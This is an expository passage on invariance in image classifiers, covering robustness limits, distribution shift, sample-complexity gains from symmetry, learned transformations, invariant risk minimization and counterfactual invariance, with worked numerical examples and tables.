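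| Wang and colleagues | added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers | ordinary convolutional network | FGSM and PGD | higher on CIFAR, mixed on damaged images |

Wang and colleagues' baseline already has shift-equivariant layers, so their results do not show what happens when a network gains or loses shift invariance. Adding a branch also gives the network more features, which may help for reasons unrelated to symmetry. Kamath and colleagues kept the design fixed, but training on more rotations makes the learning problem harder as well as the network more invariant. The theorem that worst-case training over separate orbits need not reduce accuracy does not resolve the question either, because it does not cover the distance to the decision boundary.

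The aligned distance can help distinguish these explanations when the group preserves lengths. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart after the best alignment, no invariant classifier can be correct and robust at both beyond a radius of D/2. If a network's robustness is close to this limit, it can't improve much unless the symmetry requirement is weakened. If its robustness is far below the limit, as with the single bright pixel, a better boundary could in principle recover most of the lost robustness while keeping the invariance.

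## Invariance and distribution shift

A classifier in use usually receives new images rather than altered copies of its training images, and the distribution of these new images may differ from that of the training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. For example, a network trained on upright photographs may have to classify images from a camera mounted sideways, and a network trained on images from one hospital may have to classify images from another.

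### The same error before and after the shift

Let D be the distribution of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its true label, and let T be a map from inputs to inputs. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"), define the error of a classifier h after the shift as

err(h, T(D)) = Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y],

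where (x, y) comes from D. The definition keeps the label y, so it assumes that T never changes the true label. If h(T(x)) = h(x) for every input that occurs, then

Pr[h(T(x)) ≠ y] = Pr[h(x) ≠ y],

and the error is the same before and after the shift.

The 2 × 2 images from the section on group convolution, with pixels numbered clockwise, give a small case. Upright images of class A have a bright top row, (1, 1, 0, 0), and upright images of class B have a bright diagonal, (1, 0, 1, 0). The rule "A if the second pixel is bright" is right on all upright images. So is the rule "A if some two neighbouring pixels sum to 2", which is invariant under quarter turns. If the test images are turned, the two rules have these error rates:

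| Clockwise turn of the test images | Second-pixel rule | Neighbour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 0% |
| 180° | 50% | 0% |
| 270° | 100% | 0% |

Invariance keeps a classifier's error rate the same when its inputs are transformed, but does not lower that rate. Suppose an invariant network misclassifies 8% of photographs, whether upright or rotated, and an ordinary network misclassifies 6% of upright photographs and 54% of rotated ones. The invariant network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 4% of the photographs in use are rotated.

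The proof uses a single map T, which need not belong to a group or have an inverse. The proof also extends to approximate invariance. If T changes the classifier's label on a share η of the inputs, the error rate changes by at most η. In Shifman and Weiss's tests, a random one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 2.4% of photographs, so such shifts can change its error rate on the tested photographs by at most 2.4 percentage points.

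The error of a classifier that is constant on orbits depends only on how often each combination of orbit and true label occurs. A shift that only moves images within their orbits leaves these frequencies and the error unchanged, but most real shifts change the frequencies and so can change the error.

### Shifts that leave the orbits

In one sense, transformations can describe almost any change in the distribution of inputs. Montasser and colleagues cite a theorem of Yann Brenier (1991) that, under mild assumptions, some map T turns one given distribution of vectors into another. But T need not preserve labels. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the test inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the true label is A below 0.5 and B above. The map T(x) = 2x produces the shift, but it carries 0.3, with label A, to 0.6, with label B. A classifier invariant under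 T would give both inputs the same label, so it would get one of them wrong. As with the group that every classifier has, we learn little from the existence of T unless we have separate reasons to believe that T preserves labels.

*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (Modas, 2022) reviews the shifts on which image networks fail. Networks lose accuracy on common corruptions, which are distortions, such as blur, that arise when a device records or processes an image. They mislabel objects on unusual backgrounds, such as a fish on grass. They can even lose accuracy on new photographs collected in the same way as the training set. In this last case, there is no original image to transform.

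| Shift | What changes | Does the equal-error argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera mounted sideways | every image turns by 90° | yes, for a network invariant under quarter turns |
| Blur or compression | detail disappears and has no inverse | only as far as the network is invariant to the loss |
| Snow or fog | new content covers part of the scene | only approximately, because the same scene can look many ways |
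| New camera | colour, sharpness, noise and framing | only for the parts that someone can model |
| New hospital | equipment, patients and frequency of disease | not as a whole, because different patients are not transformed copies |
| Different class frequencies | how often each class occurs | no, because no image changes |

The shift in the last row can occur without changing any image. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 2% of cats and 10% of dogs. With equally many of each, its error is 6%. If 90% of the animals are dogs, its error is 9.2%, however invariant it is. The best label for an ambiguous image can also change. If a photograph has probability 0.6 of showing a cat when the classes are equally frequent, the new frequencies change the odds of cat to dog from 0.6 : 0.4 to 0.06 : 0.36, so "dog" becomes the better answer and requiring a constant label would be a mistake.

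One response to unknown corruptions is to train on a wide range of artificial ones. Modas's method, PRIME, mixes simple random changes to an image's frequencies, geometry and colours. It can adapt a network to corruptions that nobody listed in advance, but it does not guarantee robustness to them. Modas also reports trade-offs between accuracy and robustness to corruptions.

### How many examples a known symmetry saves

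In learning theory, Shao and colleagues study what a learner gains from knowing the transformations in advance. They consider binary classification and measure the error on the original distribution, without a shift. They count the examples a learner needs to reach an error of at most ε with high probability.

Without transformations, this number grows roughly as d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible way. Shao and colleagues define two smaller versions of d. The first, d_across, counts only inputs in different orbits. The second, d_inv, also requires the classifiers that produce these labellings to be constant on the orbits.

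For example, rotating 100 upright photographs by each of the eight multiples of 45° gives 800 images, which we treat as ideal. A network flexible enough to label all 800 in every possible way has d = 800 on them, but d_across and d_inv are both 100 because the images form only 100 orbits.

The number of examples needed depends on whether some available classifier both labels the data correctly and is constant on each example's orbit. The table omits logarithmic factors and the dependence on the required confidence.

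| Best available classifier | Augmentation | Best possible learner |
|---|---|---|
| right on the data and constant on their orbits | about d_across/ε | about d_inv/ε |
| right on the data, perhaps not constant on their orbits | sometimes more than d/ε | about d_across/ε |
| wrong on some of the data | no general guarantee | about d_across/ε² |

In the first case, augmentation helps. For any set of classifiers, there is a group for which d_across is at most 5, but every learner that ignores the group needs about d/ε examples.

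But augmentation is not optimal even then, because it uses the symmetry only on the training inputs. Let the inputs be 1, 2, 3, 4 and their negatives, with the group that flips the sign. Each available classifier gives label 1 to exactly two of the positive numbers and label 0 to everything else. The true classifier gives label 1 to 1 and 2, and the data contain only 3 and 4. Training on 3 alone leaves three classifiers that fit its label of 0, and two of them mislabel 4. Augmentation adds −3 with label 0, which rules out none of the three because every available classifier gives the negative numbers label 0. For the same reason, applying the symmetry to 4 would give the correct label, since 4 must have the same label as −4.

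A better learner also uses the orbit of the test input. Every available classifier gives −4 the label 0, so if labels are constant on the orbits that occur, 4 must also have label 0. This learner needs no training examples, whereas augmentation needs a number proportional to d when there are 2d positive numbers instead of four. Shao and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why adapting a classifier to its test inputs can work.

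In the second case, augmentation can do harm. Suppose the photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the transformation swaps the background. The learner has only two classifiers to choose from, and both use just the background. One labels birds on water as water birds, and the other does the opposite. A single labelled photograph shows which one is right on the data. After augmentation, every bird appears once on each background with the same label, so each classifier gets exactly half the images right. The learner can't choose between them and may have to see a constant fraction of all the photographs.

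This harm concerns only the original distribution. If the backgrounds might change in use, the tie correctly shows that neither classifier is reliable.

Most of the results on augmentation require the transformations to form a group, but the learner that checks the test input's orbit requires only that they include the identity. Shao and colleagues leave open how to state guarantees for augmentation with sets that are not groups, such as the norm balls used in adversarial training.

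### One classifier for a family of shifts

Montasser and colleagues set a goal that does involve a shift. Given a family of transformations, they look for a classifier with low error after every one of them. Their rule picks the classifier h with the smallest value of

max err(h, T(S)), with the maximum over all T in the family,

where S is the training sample and err(h, T(S)) is the error on its transformed copy. The family need not be a group, and its members need not have inverses, but they must preserve labels and the learner must know them.

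Accuracy under a distribution shift that applies one transformation to all inputs is a weaker goal than robust accuracy, which allows a different transformation for each input. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10% of photographs after a quarter turn and a different 10% after a half turn. Either shift alone gives a 10% error, but an attacker who can choose between the two turns for each photograph causes a 20% error.

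Let d′ be the VC dimension of all classifiers of the form "apply some T from the family, then apply some available h". The rule comes within ε of the lowest worst-case error any available classifier can achieve, given a number of examples proportional to d′/ε² plus a term for the required confidence. In unfavourable cases d′ is far larger than d, and no learner restricted to the available classifiers can avoid needing the extra examples.

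For linear transformations, d′ is no larger than d if the available classifiers are all those that multiply the input by some matrix W and then apply a function f. Transforming the input by a matrix T first gives f(W(Tx)) = f((WT)x), and WT is another matrix, so the combined classifier was already available. Rotations, shifts and masks are linear when they act on an image by matrix multiplication. Montasser and colleagues extend the conclusion to convolutional networks, but this argument does not, because it needs every matrix W to be available. A convolution's matrix has repeated weights, and multiplying it by a rotation's matrix generally breaks that pattern.

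If some available classifier makes no errors under any transformation in a finite family, ordinary training on all the transformed copies is enough. Otherwise, training may choose a classifier with high error on some transformations, because it minimizes the average error. For example, a classifier with errors of 0% on upright images and 40% on rotated ones has a lower average error than one with 25% on both, but a higher maximum error.

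Montasser and colleagues' algorithm for a finite family of transformations repeats ordinary training and, after each round, puts more weight on the transformations with high error. The final classifier picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each prediction. For four quarter turns and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 1,110 rounds, so the algorithm mainly serves to prove that the reduction to ordinary training is possible.

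Minimizing the worst-case error can work poorly when the set includes a transformation under which no classifier does well. In an example from Montasser and colleagues, one classifier has errors of 1%, 1% and 49% under three transformations, and another has 49% under all three. Both have the same maximum error, so minimizing it may yield the second classifier. They therefore give another rule, which achieves low error under as many transformations as possible. This rule suits a user who is unsure which transformations the task allows.

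### Transformations learned from images

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains a model to apply transformations that nobody can write as a formula, such as adding snow to a photograph of a street sign. The training data are two sets of images, one without snow and one with it, and the sets need not show the same signs. The learned model G(x, δ) takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, which controls details such as how heavy the snow is.

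Let P_A and P_B be the distributions of the two sets of images. Training chooses G so that G(x, δ), with x from P_A and a random δ, has a distribution as close as possible to P_B. Robey uses an existing image-translation network called MUNIT, which tries to separate an image's content from its style, and usually gives δ two coordinates. The classifier then learns from

min E max ℓ(G(x, δ), y), with the minimum over the network's parameters and the maximum over δ.

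This is adversarial training with the norm ball replaced by the images that G can produce from x.

Robey trained small convolutional networks on images from one of two conditions and tested them on real images from the other. GTSRB and CURE-TSR contain images of traffic signs. "One copy" uses a single random δ for each image, "worst of ten" draws ten and keeps the one with the highest loss, and "gradient search" takes ten gradient steps in δ. Adversarial training uses pixel changes.

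| Training and test images | Ordinary | Adversarial | One copy | Worst of ten | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 35.2% | 32.9% | 60.2% | 58.1% | 40.7% |
| SVHN, bright to dark | 33.3% | 30.6% | 68.2% | 66.5% | 19.3% |
| SVHN, colour to grey | 74.5% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 74.2% | 51.8% |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 65.0% | 67.6% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 74.8% |
| CURE-TSR, daylight to dark | 47.6% | 43.6% | 73.0% | 71.4% | 67.8% |

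Robustness to small pixel changes did not help much with these shifts and often made performance slightly worse. The learned transformations helped a great deal with contrast and brightness. Robey reused the brightness model learned on GTSRB for CURE-TSR, so a model can carry over to another dataset of similar images. On overexposed CURE-TSR images, though, the same model clearly improved accuracy only with gradient search, from 66.0% to 72.8%.

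Searching for the worst δ helped little. Training on a single random copy, which is ordinary data augmentation with G, worked about as well as training on the worst of ten. Gradient search usually gave worse results, sometimes worse than ordinary training. Robey suggests that searching locally finds too narrow a range of images.

The comparison also favours the new method because G was trained on images of the target condition and the ordinary networks were not. Part of the gain therefore comes from this extra information.

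Robey replaces an assumption about pixels with the assumption that G preserves labels, but matching P_B does not guarantee that it does. If stop signs and speed-limit signs are equally common, a model that turns every sunny stop sign into a snowy speed-limit sign, and vice versa, can match the distribution of snowy images perfectly. Training on its output with the original labels would teach the network the wrong labels. G may also omit rare kinds of snow, so a classifier whose predictions stay the same under G can still fail on them.

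The learned transformations generally do not form a group. G was trained on sunny images as input, so applying it to a snowy image takes it outside its training data. Applying G twice also need not give the same result as any single application.

### Stable relations instead of constant outputs

"Invariance" has another meaning in research on distribution shift. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as hospitals or cities. It looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. The user doesn't specify any transformation of the inputs.

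Let Φ be a function that computes features from an input, let w be a classifier on those features, and let R_e be the average loss in environment e. IRM solves

min Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must minimise R_e(v∘Φ) over all v in every environment e.

The same classifier w has to be the best choice for the representation Φ in each environment separately. This is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version lets Φ output a score, fixes w = 1, and adds the penalty λ(dR_e(wΦ)/dw)², evaluated at w = 1, to the loss R_e in each environment e. The penalty is zero if slightly rescaling the score would not lower that loss.

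Take the birds again, with label y = 1 for water birds and −1 for land birds. Let s be a guess from the bird's shape, which is right 75% of the time in both environments. Let b be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. The background matches the label in 90% of the photographs in the first environment and 80% in the second. With squared error, the loss of the score wb is

E(wb − y)² = w² − 2wE[by] + 1,

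which is lowest at w = E[by]. This is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second, so the background fails the condition. For the shape, the best w is 0.5 in both environments, so it passes. If the errors of s and b are independent given the label, no weighted sum of the two passes unless the background's weight is zero.

A classifier trained in the ordinary way on the pooled data would rely mainly on the background, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. In a new environment, the background predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time, while the shape is still right 75% of the time.

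The loss has to depend on more than whether the predicted label is correct. If R_e only counted wrong labels, following the background would be the best use of b in both environments, so the background would pass the invariance test.

Neither IRM's condition nor invariance under input transformations implies the other. The share of blue pixels in a photograph is exactly invariant under quarter turns, but its relation to the bird's species can change from one lake to another. Conversely, a shape detector that works only on upright birds can satisfy IRM's condition if the birds are upright in every environment, even though its output changes when the image is rotated. Checking IRM's condition requires labelled data from each environment, whereas one can check group invariance without labels by comparing outputs on an orbit.

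### How invariant risk minimization fails

Two environments may not expose a shortcut. Suppose some photographs carry a watermark t, coded as 1 or −1, which matches the label in 80% of cases in the first environment and 90% in the second. The background has the opposite pattern, 90% and 80%. Each feature fails the test alone, but their sum b + t passes. If the two are independent given the label, then in both environments

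E[(b + t)y] = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and E[(b + t)²] = 2 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 2.96,

so the best weight is 1.4/2.96 ≈ 0.47 in both. The sum also predicts the label much better than the shape does, with a squared error of 0.34 instead of 0.75, so IRM has no reason to discard it. With ties broken at random, the sign of b + t is right 85% of the time in training. If both shortcuts match only 10% of the time in a new environment, it is right 10% of the time.

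A third environment with other percentages would usually expose this sum, but more shortcuts can require more environments. Arguing that a feature will stay reliable in unseen environments also requires assuming a causal model of how the data arise.

Finite samples cause another problem. With 100 photographs from each environment, the shape might predict the label correctly on 79 in one and 71 in the other by chance. The best weights are then 0.58 and 0.42, so a strict test rejects the one feature that should pass. Montasser and colleagues cite two critiques from 2021 that found IRM is sensitive to finite samples and that ordinary training sometimes does better on new environments.

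### Counterfactual invariance

Counterfactual invariance shares something with both meanings. Let X(z) be the photograph that the camera would have recorded if the background had been z and nothing unaffected by the background had changed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to the background if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all backgrounds z and z′.

Like group invariance, this requires the same output on different inputs. In Shao and colleagues' bird example, swapping land and water is its own inverse, so the two requirements coincide. But a real photograph shows X(z) for only one background, and no formula computes X(z) for the others. Pasting the bird onto another scene only approximates it, because a different background would also change the light and reflections.

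Counterfactual invariance can also require a classifier to give images of different scenes the same label. If two different birds would look the same in thick fog, a classifier that is counterfactually invariant to fog must give both birds the same label in clear weather too. Invariance to blurring has the same effect.

Because the missing photographs are unavailable, a practical test has to use statistics, as IRM does. Let Z be the actual background, and suppose that, within each species, Z is independent of what the photographs would look like on any fixed background z₀. For a counterfactually invariant f, the output f(X) always equals f(X(z₀)), so

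Pr[f(X) = a | Y = y, Z = z] = Pr[f(X(z₀)) = a | Y = y],

which does not depend on z. Among water birds, for instance, the classifier should answer "water bird" equally often on land and on water. If it does so for 95% of those on water and 60% of those on land, it is not counterfactually invariant. Equal percentages do not prove the opposite, since changing the background could reverse the label of some birds in one direction and of equally many others in the other.

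If a new environment changes only how often each species appears on each background, a counterfactually invariant classifier's error rate on each species stays the same. This follows from the equal-error argument, with an imagined change of background as the transformation. If the overall frequency of each species also stays the same, so does the total error rate.

IRM's condition can still fail for such a classifier. Suppose it is right on 75% of each class. When the classes are equally common, 75% of the birds it classifies as water birds are water birds. When 10% of the birds are water birds, the figure is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.225) = 25%. The classifier responds to each photograph as before, but the relation between its output and the label has changed.
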